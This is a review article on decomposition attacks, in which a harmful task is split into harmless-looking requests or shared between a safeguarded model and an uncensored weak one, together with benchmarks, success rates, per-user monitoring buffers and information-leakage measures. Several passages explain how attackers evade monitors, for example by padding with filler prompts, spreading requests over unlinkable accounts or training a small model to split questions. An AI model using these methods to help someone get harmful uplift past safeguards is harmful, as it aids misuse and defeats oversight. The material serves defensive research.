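# Splitting harmful tasks into harmless-looking requests: the evidence, the defences and the limits of checking AI outputs one at a time

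## What it means to split a harmful task into harmless requests

A decomposition attack is a way to get an AI system to help with a harmful task it would refuse if asked outright. The attacker splits the task into smaller requests that each look harmless, sends them separately and combines the answers. The targets are large language models, the programs behind services such as ChatGPT and Claude. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) call the strategy characteristic of cases in AI companies' own misuse reports.

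*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) gives a formal definition in which a user with a harmful intent h sends a sequence of requests q₁, …, qₖ. No single request is enough to accomplish h, but together they are. The definition doesn't require any trick in the wording, so every request can be honest about what it asks for.

A request can fall short of h and still look alarming, so Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. The service must refuse the harmful task when the attacker asks for it directly. The attacker's own, less capable model must be unable to finish the task unaided, since otherwise the attacker wouldn't need the service. Each request must also be one that a check should allow when it looks at that request alone.

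### Safeguards that judge one request

AI companies use several layers of safeguards to keep their models from answering harmful requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a note on the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, lists the model's refusals, classifiers that run alongside the model, and offline detection.

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on examples of disallowed requests until it declines similar ones. The model's input is normally the current conversation, so whether it refuses depends on what that conversation contains.

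A classifier is a separate and usually smaller AI system that scores text and triggers some action when the score passes a threshold. The action might be to refuse the request or to pass it to a less capable model, as happens when a biology classifier fires on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). An input classifier scores the user's request, an output classifier scores the answer, and an exchange classifier scores the two together.

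Checking an answer together with its question helps. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, had people attack two versions of Anthropic's safeguards to extract detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. They counted a method as a serious vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight. Attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against separate input and output classifiers. Against an exchange classifier, which reads each answer alongside its question, they found 2 in 226,000, or about half the rate. The counts are small and the two systems guarded different models, but a lower rate is what one would expect, because some answers look harmless unless they are read with the question.

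Speed and cost make it harder to extend the context beyond one exchange or one conversation. Sun and colleagues point out that a check on the request alone can finish before the first word of the answer appears, while a check on the answer must either delay the text or risk blocking it after the user has read some of it. Anthropic's first classifier system raised computing costs by 23%. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the cost of their later design partly by running a classifier that needs little compute on all traffic and one that needs more on only about a tenth of it.

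Sometimes a service has no way to link related requests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), some requests sent through the company's API carry no lasting conversation identifier. The monitor for unauthorised behaviour by the model itself still checks those requests, but it cannot join them into one history.

### Parts A, B and C

Suppose a forbidden result needs three parts, A, B and C. No part gives the result by itself, but anyone who has all three can assemble it. Ordinary users have their own reasons to ask for each part. A student may want A for a course, and an engineer may want B to repair a product. A matched benign request is an ordinary user's request for the same piece of help that an attacker needs.

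Serious harmful projects tend to have many parts even when nobody splits them deliberately. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes testing whether the model can help someone through the long, multi-step work that a chemical or biological weapon requires, rather than studying single prompts and replies.

A classifier that recognises every request for A, however the user phrases it, is little help, because the request doesn't show what the person will do with A. By Bayes' rule, the odds that someone asking for A is an attacker, once the classifier has scored the text, are the earlier odds multiplied by a ratio: the probability that an attacker would send that text, divided by the probability that an ordinary user would. If attackers ask for A in the same words as everyone else, the ratio is 1, so with one attacker per 1,000 ordinary users, the odds are still 1 to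 1,000 after the classifier runs. A rule that stops 80% of attackers' requests for A on their text alone then also stops 80% of ordinary users' requests.

The argument holds only if the attacker's requests are worded like ordinary ones and every part of the task has an ordinary use. If attackers word their requests clumsily, a classifier may be able to detect them. If only attackers want C, the service can refuse C to everyone, which puts the forbidden result out of reach even if the service provides A and B freely.

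Such splits exist, at least in programming. Sun and colleagues built 91 harmful programming tasks that together need 365 pieces of functionality, and collected 11,393 benign requests for the same pieces. A benign request counted only if its answer passed the same software tests as the answer to the attacker's request. Because language models wrote the benign requests, the collection shows that each piece has plausible innocent uses, but not how often real people ask for it.

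Better classifiers reduce mistakes. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, then rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it for an update in August 2026. In the company's tests, the update cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%. The gains came on questions whose text differs from dangerous research, such as what a lab result means. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked because legitimate work in those fields can look just like dangerous work. For example, scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic plans to open access in those fields to vetted researchers, which means gathering evidence about the person instead of the request.

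### How the attack differs from a jailbreak

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's refusal training and obtain harmful help directly. Companies have made progress against jailbreaks. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This improvement does not help against split tasks, because a person who plainly asks for one harmless-looking piece has no refusal to overcome.

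Gradual escalation is a jailbreak spread over a conversation. The attacker starts with a mild request and moves closer to the target with each message, until the model gives a prohibited answer that it would have refused at the start. In a decomposition attack, by contrast, no individual answer has to be prohibited, and the harm lies only in the combination, as Sun and colleagues put it.

One kind of jailbreak resembles task splitting. In what Cunningham and colleagues call a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters fragments of a forbidden question through a long, innocent-looking prompt and has the model put them back together. This gets past some input classifiers, but the assembly happens inside the service, and they found that such attacks often become detectable once the model starts to respond. With A, B and C, the attacker combines the answers outside the service, which is called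 pooling, so the service never handles the finished result.

### Turns, sessions and accounts

A stateless defence judges each request on its own, while a stateful defence also uses earlier requests. Refusals and classifiers are stateless when they work without any history. A checker that requires a proof of safety for each output is also stateless, unless it keeps a record of what it has already released. *TwinGate* (2026), which proposes a stateful system, cites earlier benchmark results in which stateless checks missed harmful intent that an attacker had spread over several requests and wrongly flagged legitimate work that takes many steps.

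How much history a defence needs depends on where the attacker sends the parts. The simplest case is one conversation, with A in an early message and C in a late one. Pramod and colleagues' harmful test conversations contain three to thirteen such requests, with a median of seven. A monitor that reads the whole conversation has all the parts, but recognising what they add up to is difficult. OpenAI already scans the messages in a conversation in two stages. A fast classifier identifies the topic, and a slower reasoning model checks whatever the classifier flags.

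The attacker can also open a new conversation for each part. A check that sees only the current conversation can't connect the parts, so the provider needs a record attached to the user. Brown and colleagues define a stateful defence at the user level, in which the provider keeps some of a user's past queries and responses under a stable identifier, looks for accumulating evidence of misuse, and blocks the user when there is enough. OpenAI does something related when it escalates accounts that pass certain risk thresholds and gives its monitors a wider context for high-risk users. The large services are therefore no longer purely stateless, though they monitor most closely the accounts that already look suspicious.

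Splitting a task across several accounts, or several companies' services, creates a different kind of problem. OpenAI's threat model for GPT-6 Astra includes users who combine "individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products, and tools". Sun and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two imaginary worlds. In both, the service's log shows three accounts that ask for A, B and C. The accounts belong to three unconnected strangers in one world, and in the other to one person who combines the answers on a private computer. Because the logs are identical, any rule based only on the log leads to the same decisions in both worlds, even though only one contains an attack.

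The example assumes unlinkable accounts, meaning accounts that belong to one party but that the provider can't reliably connect. Shared payment details or telltale timing would help the provider distinguish them from the accounts of unrelated users. If the attacker gets A from one company, B from another and C from a third, no company's log contains all three requests.

### Counting right and wrong flags

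A detector's recall is the share of real attacks it catches. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests, conversations or users it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises both, so recall means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

A third measure, AUC (the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate), summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen harmful item a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

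Brown and colleagues used AUC to compare split tasks with jailbreaks. They took biology questions that leading models refuse and questions that the models answer, turned both into attack prompts, and tested how well a detector could identify the prompts that came from refused questions. Llama Guard 3, an openly available safety classifier, scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on the pieces of split tasks. After training on examples of the attacks it would face, it scored 0.89 and 0.76. The pieces were harder to detect than jailbreaks, but the classifier still did better than chance, which suggests that their wording differed somewhat from that of the harmless ones. A larger general-purpose model, Llama 3 70B, improved from 0.71 to 0.86 when it could read up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts in a user's history together.

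A detector with a respectable AUC can still be unusable, because attackers are rare. If a service has one million ordinary users and 100 attackers, a detector with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate will flag 80 attackers and 10,000 ordinary users. An investigator who opens the flagged cases at random will go through about 126 for each attacker found. The table keeps recall at 80% and varies the false-positive rate. This makes the stricter settings look better than they are, because in practice a stricter threshold also catches fewer attackers.

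| False-positive rate | Attackers flagged | Ordinary users flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 100,000 | 0.08% |
| 1% | 80 | 10,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 1,000 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 80 | 100 | 44% |

This effect is hard to see in test collections. In a collection of 1,000 attackers and 1,000 ordinary users, the same detector at a 1% false-positive rate would make 800 correct flags and 10 wrong ones, so it would look excellent. For this reason, Pramod and colleagues avoid scores that depend on the proportion of attacks, and instead report recall with the false-positive rate held below 10%. This is a sensible way to compare monitors, but the top row of the table shows what a 10% false-positive rate would mean if a service monitored every user.

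Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, down from 0.38% for the first version. These are shares of traffic rather than users. If each exchange carried an independent 0.05% chance of a false flag, a user with 100 exchanges would have nearly a 5% chance of being falsely flagged at least once.

In practice, flags are not independent, because they cluster on certain users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's paper on that first version, reports a false-positive rate of 1.5% on general chemistry questions and 26% on expert-level ones. Larger classifiers did better on such questions at the same level of protection, so more capable classifiers can close part of the gap. They may not help with a benign request for A, however, because its text can be identical to the attacker's, whereas chemistry exam questions differ from requests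 for weapons. A service can have a very low false-positive rate overall and still repeatedly block the people who need A, B or C for their work.

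## Measuring how much the pieces help: strong models combined with weak ones

A service that refuses part C to everyone stops the attack only if the attacker can't get C elsewhere, and often they can. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its internal parameters, and run it on private hardware where no company sees the requests. The best open-weight models have usually lagged behind the best commercial ones, but C may be easy enough for them. The attacker can then ask a commercial service for the difficult, harmless-looking parts and use the open-weight model to produce C, the openly harmful part.

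Research on this attack calls the commercial system, which is capable and has safeguards, the strong model. The weak model is less capable, and the attacker runs it without safeguards. Weak models are easy to find. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the AI security company 10a Labs (2026) counted 3,471 original models on the sharing site Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed the refusal training. Other users had repackaged each one 2.4 times on average.

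### The first experiments with combined models

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt argued in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024; presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2025) that a developer can't establish that a model is safe to release by testing it in isolation. They consider a strong model that passes such a test because it refuses harmful tasks, and a weak model that passes because it isn't good enough to complete them. Someone who uses both may still be able to complete a harmful task, even if the strong model never produces anything harmful.

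They define this formally as a game of up to N rounds. In each round, the attacker looks at all the earlier prompts and outputs, picks a model and sends it a prompt. The attacker wins if any output passes a fixed test for the harmful result. With only one model available, the game reduces to ordinary misuse, so any advantage from having several must come from the models' different strengths. The attacker must also be limited, because someone who could already produce the result would win without any real help. Jones and colleagues limited the attacker by fixing its strategy in advance and running it automatically.

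They studied two kinds of strategy. In manual decomposition, a person splits the task into a hard but harmless part for the strong model and an easy but harmful part for the weak one. In automated decomposition, the weak model generates harmless tasks that resemble the harmful one, the strong model solves them, and the weak model uses the solutions as worked examples when it attempts the real task. The strong model's answers may then show the weak model how to produce the final result without containing any part of it. This makes defence harder than the example of A, B and C suggests, because ordinary requests that teach a relevant skill can also help an attacker.

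The table compares combinations of models with each model alone. For a model alone, it normally gives the better of two results, one from a single prompt and one from using that model for every step of the split task. The second result matters because splitting a task might improve the work even without a second model. DALL-E 3 has only the single-prompt result, because image editing wasn't available for it at the time.

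| Task and models | Weak model alone | Strong model alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a planted security flaw: Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus | 3.3% | 0% | 42.7% |
| The same: Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Opus | 24.3% | 0% | 49.7% |
| The same: Mixtral 8x7B and Claude 3 Opus | 25.3% | 0% | 31.3% |
| Explicit images, everyday activities: Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DALL-E 3 | 4% | 0% | 14% |
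| Explicit images, unrealistic settings: same models | 2% | 0% | 30% |
| Explicit images, unusual poses: same models | 12% | 1% | 54% |
| Hacking scripts: Mixtral 8x7B and Claude 3 Opus | 10.8% | 1.5% | 21.5% |

The code and image tasks used manual decomposition. The hacking scripts used automated decomposition, as did a fourth task, writing tweets that would lower a reader's opinion of a politician. The combination of models beat the better single model by 5% when the tweets targeted one reader and by 33% when they had to persuade two at once. GPT-4 simulated the readers from the tweet histories of accounts tied to a Russian disinformation operation.

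On their own, the models failed for the expected reasons. Claude 3 Sonnet and Opus refused at least 96% of the hacking requests. The two weak models answered 99% of them, mostly with scripts that didn't work.

GPT-4 also judged whether each piece of code worked and contained the flaw. Jones and colleagues had about 12,000 outputs to grade and considered experts too expensive, and some of the researchers struggled to assess the code without a model's help. An unreliable judge could shift all the rates but is unlikely to explain a jump from 3% to 43%, especially as the attack was not designed to win the judge's approval. The gain for Mixtral 8x7B on the same task is only 6 points, which might be due to chance. The image results don't depend on a model's judgement, because the researchers labelled the images themselves, in shuffled order and without knowing which method had produced each one.

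The experiments don't show whether splitting works better than a jailbreak, because Jones and colleagues made only light attempts to jailbreak the strong models. Brown and colleagues also report that later models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, don't refuse the example tasks in the Jones paper, so an attacker would have no reason to split them.

### Choosing questions that can show uplift

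Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in the paper first titled *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*, set out to build a test without these gaps. They called it Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses. It measures misuse uplift, the added capacity for harm that an attacker gains from a particular model. As a formula:

misuse uplift = success rate with the weak and strong models together − success rate with the weak model alone

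By this measure, Claude 3 Opus added 39 points to Llama 2 70B on the flawed-code task, 25 to Mistral 7B and 6 to Mixtral 8x7B. How much a strong model helps an attacker can therefore depend heavily on which weak model the attacker combines it with.

A question can reveal uplift only if it meets three conditions. First, it must be too hard for the weak model to answer alone. Many older tests are too easy. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, completed more than 90% of the tasks in HarmBench, a common collection of harmful requests. Second, the strong model must refuse the question, since otherwise the attacker can just ask it directly. WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark on knowledge related to weapons, fails this condition because its makers chose material that borders on dangerous information but isn't dangerous. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of its questions.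 Third, a strong model without safeguards must be able to answer the question. If it can't, an attack could fail because the question is too hard rather than because the safeguards worked.

To find such questions, Brown and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to make them harder and more dangerous. Several strong models without safeguards then answered the new versions, and the researchers kept only the questions on which all of these models chose the same answer. From those, they kept the ones that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused. Finally, they gave the remaining questions to two weak models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral 8x22B, and kept those that the weak models got wrong on at least four of five runs.

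This left 50 biology questions from 4,800 candidates, or about 1%. (An appendix instead gives 7,500 candidates over three rounds and 57 survivors, of which the researchers dropped the seven most similar to others.) Because so few questions survived, the results apply to tasks that an attacker has a strong reason to split, and they don't measure how common such tasks are.

The questions seem to be hard in the intended way. Across ten models, the ranking on these questions closely matched the ranking on general biology ability, with a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.11 for WMDP's biology questions.

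### Results by model

In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B wrote smaller questions, the strong model answered them, and Qwen2.5-7B read the answers and chose an option. The attack could call the strong model up to twelve times per question. Four jailbreak methods, including a form of gradual escalation, had the same limit.

| Strong model | Best of four jailbreaks | Decomposition, two versions |
|---|---|---|
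| GPT-5 | 18.7% | 45.3–50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.7% | 41.6–46.0% |
| o3 | 56.7% | 52.0–68.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.3% | 52.8–65.6% |
| GPT-4o | 70.7% | 68.4–74.0% |
| o1-preview | 76.0% | 60.4–64.0% |
| o3-mini | 86.1% | 81.2–82.0% |

One version of the attack followed earlier work. For the other, Brown and colleagues first trained the small model to split questions better, using only harmless exam questions. This raised the result on o3 from 52.0% to 68.8%. An attacker can therefore improve the method without sending any harmful material to a service that might detect it.

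GPT-5, which the researchers added in a 2026 revision, refused most reliably. Asked directly, it gave the right answer 1.3% of the time. Decomposition did far better against it than any jailbreak. On models that refused less, such as o1-preview and o3-mini, jailbreaks worked as well or better. The paper describes decomposition as the strongest attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet too, but the two methods were roughly equal there, with 46.0% for decomposition and 46.7% for the best jailbreak. If companies keep making their models more resistant to jailbreaks, more models will presumably resemble GPT-5, and decomposition will become the more attractive method.

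The 1.3% is a misleading baseline, however, because refusals count as wrong answers, while guessing among four options is right 25% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B alone scores close to that. GPT-5's misuse uplift is therefore about 20 to 25 points, not the 44 to 49 that a comparison with direct questions suggests. The best jailbreak against GPT-5 scored 18.7%, which is below guessing, so by the same standard it gave no uplift.

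The scores are also based on only fifty questions. A score near 50% therefore has a standard error of about 7 points, so most of the differences between attacks in the table could be chance. The gap between decomposition and jailbreaks on GPT-5 is much harder to explain by chance.

Two comparisons suggest that the gain comes from the strong model's answers, not from splitting itself. When Qwen2.5-7B answered its own smaller questions, it scored between 27.6% and 33.2%, and asking more questions had no clear benefit. When GPT-4.1 answered the questions for another weak model, Mixtral 8x22B, accuracy rose steadily as the number of questions increased. On WMDP, where strong models don't refuse, splitting did worse than asking directly. Refusals therefore make the attacker lose some accuracy even when the attacker can work around them.

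The strong model sometimes refuses a piece as well, but these refusals made little difference in a side experiment with 126 easier questions. Decomposition succeeded on 84% of the questions, and adding a jailbreak for the refused pieces raised that only to 87%.

Gains on cybersecurity were smaller. Brown and colleagues attribute this partly to the models' readiness to answer such questions directly, which leaves less to gain from splitting them. The cybersecurity set has only 15 questions, so each one accounts for almost 7 percentage points.

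### What a correct answer means in this test

The answer key is the set of options that several strong models agreed on. Models trained on similar text can make the same mistake, and when they do, the key is wrong. Help from a strong model then pushes the weak model towards that mistake, which is scored as a success. The scores therefore measure how well strong models' beliefs reach the weak model through the split-up requests, and they measure real knowledge only to the extent that those beliefs are true.

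Multiple choice also makes the attacker's work easier. The weak model is given the four options when it writes its smaller questions, which indicate roughly what to ask about. A person with a real project has no such list, and choosing the right option doesn't show that someone could carry out the laboratory work. Other features of the test make the attack look weaker than it might be in practice. A patient attacker can send more than twelve requests, follow up on unclear answers and bring some expertise. Researchers can avoid all-or-nothing scoring by measuring in bits how far the answers narrow down the possibilities, but that alone wouldn't make the task more realistic.

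### When the weak model improves

Qwen2.5-7B was a small model even in 2025. Brown and colleagues repeated the biology test with four much larger open-weight models in its place, using six smaller questions each time.

| Attacker's own model | Alone | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34% | 71% | 81% |
| Kimi K2 | 50% | 76% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 78% | 88% |
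| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 73% | 85% |

Llama and Kimi appear to gain between 26 and 47 points, but both refused some of the questions when working alone, and a determined attacker would use a version with the refusals removed. The Qwen models give a fairer estimate. GPT-5 added 10 points to one and nothing to the other, while Gemini 2.5 added 20 and 12, with margins of error of about 4 to 6 points.

Qwen2.5-72B alone also did better than the small Qwen model with GPT-5's help, scoring 68% compared with about 50%. Anyone with the hardware to run the larger model would have gained more by switching to it than by splitting questions for GPT-5. The filter had removed questions that two particular weak models could answer, but existing open-weight models could answer many of the remaining ones.

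This is compatible with the finding of Jones and colleagues that combinations generally succeed more often as the weak model gets better. A better weak model raises the attacker's total success rate, but it can also reduce the uplift, which is the part of that success that the strong model contributes. The total matters for judging how dangerous the attacker is, while the uplift matters for judging how much a company could achieve by detecting split tasks, since the attacker keeps the rest even if the company blocks every request.

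Brown and colleagues give three reasons why a strong model might still matter once open-weight models catch up. First, the weak model in the experiment can stand in for a person with limited expertise, who would gain from help that another model doesn't need. Second, a commercial service may run the same model a hundred times faster than the attacker's computer, or connect it to better tools. Third, two models of similar overall ability can be good at different things. The experiment gives some support to the third reason, because Gemini 2.5 improved even Qwen3-235B's results, but it didn't test the other two.

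### Detecting the pieces

In the same study's detection test, Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 0.60 on pieces and 0.71 on jailbreaks. The test was demanding because its harmless pieces came from WMDP questions, which also concern biology near a sensitive subject.

The classifier improved to 0.76 on pieces only after training on a fifth of the attack prompts. In effect, the defender knew which model the attacker was using and the subject of the attack, though a real provider would often know neither.

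An AUC of 0.76 may sound usable, but the error rates at high recall are poor. With one harmful prompt in every ten, a classifier that judged prompts singly and caught 90% of the harmful ones was right in 15.6% of its flags. With one in a hundred, it was right in 1.5%. Both figures imply that it flagged more than half of the harmless prompts. (The paper labels a column in these results "FPR", but the numbers there are the share of flags that were wrong, which is a different quantity from the false-positive rate.)

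### A buffer of each user's most suspicious requests

Brown and colleagues propose judging users instead of individual prompts. A classifier scores how harmful each prompt looks, and the provider keeps each user's highest-scoring prompts across sessions in a buffer. When the user sends a new request, a language model reads the buffer, starting with the most suspicious prompts, and looks for a pattern of misuse. If it finds one, the provider blocks the user's later requests.

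The buffer raised the AUC of the trained version of Llama Guard 3 only from 0.76 to 0.79, but it raised that of the much larger Llama 3 70B from 0.71 to 0.86. The larger model was worse at classifying single prompts but better at detecting what several had in common. The provider needs to store only about 30 prompts per user and make one extra model call per request.

The buffer holds the most suspicious prompts rather than the latest ones because an attacker could evade a monitor that read only a user's last 30 prompts. The attacker could put enough harmless requests between the pieces that no two pieces appeared in the same 30 prompts. Ranking by suspicion prevents this as long as the pieces score higher than the harmless requests.

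With an AUC of 0.76, a randomly chosen harmless prompt outscores a randomly chosen piece 24% of the time. At that rate, about 125 harmless prompts would include 30 that look worse than a typical piece, enough to fill the buffer. An attacker would need more filler if it were about everyday subjects, which would score lower than the biology prompts in this test. But heavy users send hundreds of prompts anyway. Brown and colleagues found that filler still caused many more errors in every classifier they tried.

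They also report that the buffer still works well when harmful prompts become very rare. At 90% recall, between 13% and 19% of its flags were correct, whether one prompt in 10 was harmful or one in 4,000. For the classifier that judged single prompts, that share fell to almost zero. This comparison is weaker than it looks because one method flags users and the other flags prompts, and only the share of harmful prompts falls as the attacker adds filler. The user histories in the main detection test were also just 10 to 400 prompts long, so at one harmful prompt in 4,000, most attackers' histories would contain no harmful prompt. The steady 13% to 19% may therefore mainly reflect the share of the test's users who were attackers. The improvement in AUC is better evidence that the buffer helps.

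A buffer for each user also depends on the provider knowing which requests come from the same user. The researchers point out that creating new accounts takes time and money and may leave traces. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) later studied attackers who spread a task over many accounts, which calls for monitors that compare conversations across accounts.

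### Newer models and better tests

Work from 2026 has mostly changed the design of the test instead of repeating the 50 biology questions on newer models. Some of it covers related attacks. In Cisco's comparison of 15 models, 2.74% of single-prompt attacks and 24.68% of attacks spread over a conversation succeeded against GPT-5.4, compared with 2.19% and 11.16% against Claude Opus 4.5. *Structural Safety Generalisation in Agentic AI Setups* describes a test of whether five models still recognise a harmful query when its parts lie in separate files or go to separate AI helpers. The results varied widely by model. Both tests measure whether a model can be led into helping with something it should refuse, but they don't measure misuse uplift because they don't compare the outcome with what a weak model could do alone.

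The 91 programming tasks that Sun and colleagues assembled come closer, since the attacker's local model can't complete them unaided. They also remove the weakness in the answer key. A realised success required the answer to every piece to pass its own software test and the assembled program to pass a test of the whole task. These rules make guessing and shared mistakes much less of a problem. But a task could enter the collection only if it had a split into permissible requests, so the results don't show what share of harmful programming tasks can be split.

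Pramod and colleagues confirmed on nine models that detection improves when monitors read the conversation so far, with AUCs 0.033 to 0.089 higher than when monitors saw one message at a time. GPT-5.6 Luna was at the low end of that range. Scores were far higher than in the 2025 study, with ready-made safety classifiers reaching 0.90 to 0.93 on split tasks, compared with 0.60 for Llama Guard 3.

Most of that difference probably comes from the test. Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, scored 0.904 on the new benchmark without any history, whereas the closely related Llama 3 70B scored 0.71 on single prompts in the older one. The new benchmark uses synthetic conversations, while the older one compared pieces of refused biology questions with pieces of similar questions that models answer. How well a monitor appears to work therefore depends heavily on how closely the harmless examples resemble the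 attack.

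## Information leakage: why harmless answers can add up

In the experiments so far, a strong model that gave only permitted answers still helped a weak model reach a forbidden one. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) had already argued in *LLM Censorship* that no check on single outputs can prevent this. They model a check as a function that passes a text unchanged if it belongs to a permitted set and otherwise replaces it with a permitted text, such as a refusal. Their argument mainly concerns semantic checks, which judge a text by its meaning instead of looking for listed words.

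The meaning of a computer program is what it does when it runs. Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour is permitted. The theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real ones, as the researchers concede. A provider could also refuse every program whose behaviour its check can't determine, though that would block many harmless programs.

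Their argument about ordinary text assumes that the user has taught the model a code that isn't available to the check. Any harmless-looking output could then be an encoded forbidden text. A check that must block everything the user might decode into something forbidden therefore has to block all texts or none. The argument holds only if the model applies the code reliably and the check has no access to the user's instructions, so it doesn't rule out a check that reads input and output together, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does.

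A user can split a task without writing code. Glukhov and colleagues describe a "mosaic prompt", in which a forbidden text w consists of permitted pieces e₁, …, eₙ joined by a structure S, so that w = S(e₁, …, eₙ). The user requests each piece in a separate conversation and supplies the structure. The check can confirm that each piece is permitted, but it has no access to the other pieces or to S. A provider could restrict the service to a list of approved answers and examine all their combinations in advance, but even 1,000 approved answers form more than a quadrillion sets of six.

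Taken alone, this argument would make even single letters count as dangerous, since every forbidden text consists of them. Yet a model that prints letters is no help to someone who would have to know the text already to arrange them. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues make this point themselves, and in the 2024 version, titled *Position*, they also acknowledge that they had concentrated on worst cases. How dangerous the pieces are depends on how much the attacker learns from them, which the 2023 argument provides no way to measure.

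### Two kinds of attacker

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*. They start by separating two goals.

A security adversary wants the model to produce a forbidden output. Each input has a set of forbidden outputs, and the adversary scores 1 if the model's output is in that set and 0 otherwise. The model is secure if no input leads to a score of 1. Most jailbreak tests use this kind of scoring.

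An inferential adversary wants the answer to a forbidden question and doesn't care which outputs lead to it. This attacker starts with some belief about the answer and updates it by asking the model up to k questions. Success is measured by how much the belief changes, so an attack can partly succeed. A model can be perfectly secure against the security adversary and still reveal the full answer to the inferential adversary.

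### Measuring what the attacker learns

For a question with one right answer, the measure is:

leakage = belief afterwards × ln(belief afterwards ÷ belief beforehand)

Both beliefs are probabilities the attacker assigns to the right answer. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits. If belief rises from 0.25 to 0.9, the ratio is 3.6, its logarithm is 1.28, and the leakage is 0.9 × 1.28, or about 1.15 nats.

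| Belief beforehand | Belief afterwards | Logarithm of the ratio | Leakage in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 1.28 | 1.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 2.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 6.80 | 6.12 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | −0.92 | −0.09 |

The second and third rows show why the formula multiplies by the final belief. Belief grows ninefold in both, so the logarithm is the same. But an attacker who ends at 0.9 is nearly sure of the right answer, while one who ends at 0.009 still thinks that answer is almost certainly wrong. Multiplying by the final belief makes the rise to 0.9 count 100 times as much as the rise to 0.009.

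Answers that each leak a little information can together leak a lot. Suppose the attacker considers four options equally likely, and each of three harmless answers rules out a different wrong option. Any one of these answers alone raises the attacker's belief in the right option from 1/4 to 1/3, a leakage of 0.096 nats. All three together raise it to 1, a leakage of 1.39 nats, which is nearly five times the sum of the three separate leakages.

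An answer that misleads the attacker gives a negative score, as in the last row of the table. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) treats negative leakage as a gain in privacy, since the attacker would have done better to keep the earlier belief. But the formula here barely reflects such losses. From a starting belief of 0.25, the score can't fall below −0.092, and it returns to zero as belief in the right answer vanishes, so an attacker who becomes certain of a wrong answer scores the same as one who learns nothing.

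This makes averages hard to interpret. An attack could give the attacker no useful information and still make them certain of one of the four options, chosen at random. It would score 1.39 nats a quarter of the time and zero otherwise, for an average of 0.35 nats, even though the attacker would be right no more often than before.

### Decomposition against a jailbreak

Glukhov and colleagues tested the measure on biology and chemistry questions from the multiple-choice benchmark WMDP. They kept only the questions that Llama Guard 3 flagged as unsafe, 35 in biology and 64 in chemistry. The strong model was Llama 3.1 70B, and Llama Guard 3 filtered its inputs and outputs.

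The attacker used one of two small models, Mistral 7B or Llama 3.1 8B. In the decomposition attack, the small model generated two rounds of three smaller questions, then used the answers to choose an option. The researchers compared this with a version of PAIR, an automated jailbreak in which one model repeatedly rewrites a prompt after each reply. They measured the attacker's belief as the probabilities the small model gave the options before and after each attack. The ranges in the table are standard errors.

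| Attack and attacker's model | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry | Flags per attack, biology / chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition, Mistral 7B | 0.95 ± 0.22 | 0.48 ± 0.10 | 0.34 / 0.30 |
| PAIR, Mistral 7B | 0.43 ± 0.12 | 0.32 ± 0.12 | 1.15 / 2.07 |
| Decomposition, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 ± 0.09 | 0.38 ± 0.05 | 0.03 / 0.11 |
| PAIR, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.28 ± 0.06 | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 0.13 / 0.58 |

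Decomposition leaked more information in all four comparisons. The difference was statistically significant for Mistral on biology (p = 0.034), Llama on biology (p = 0.0055) and Llama on chemistry (p = 0.0004). The difference for Mistral on chemistry could easily be chance (p = 0.32).

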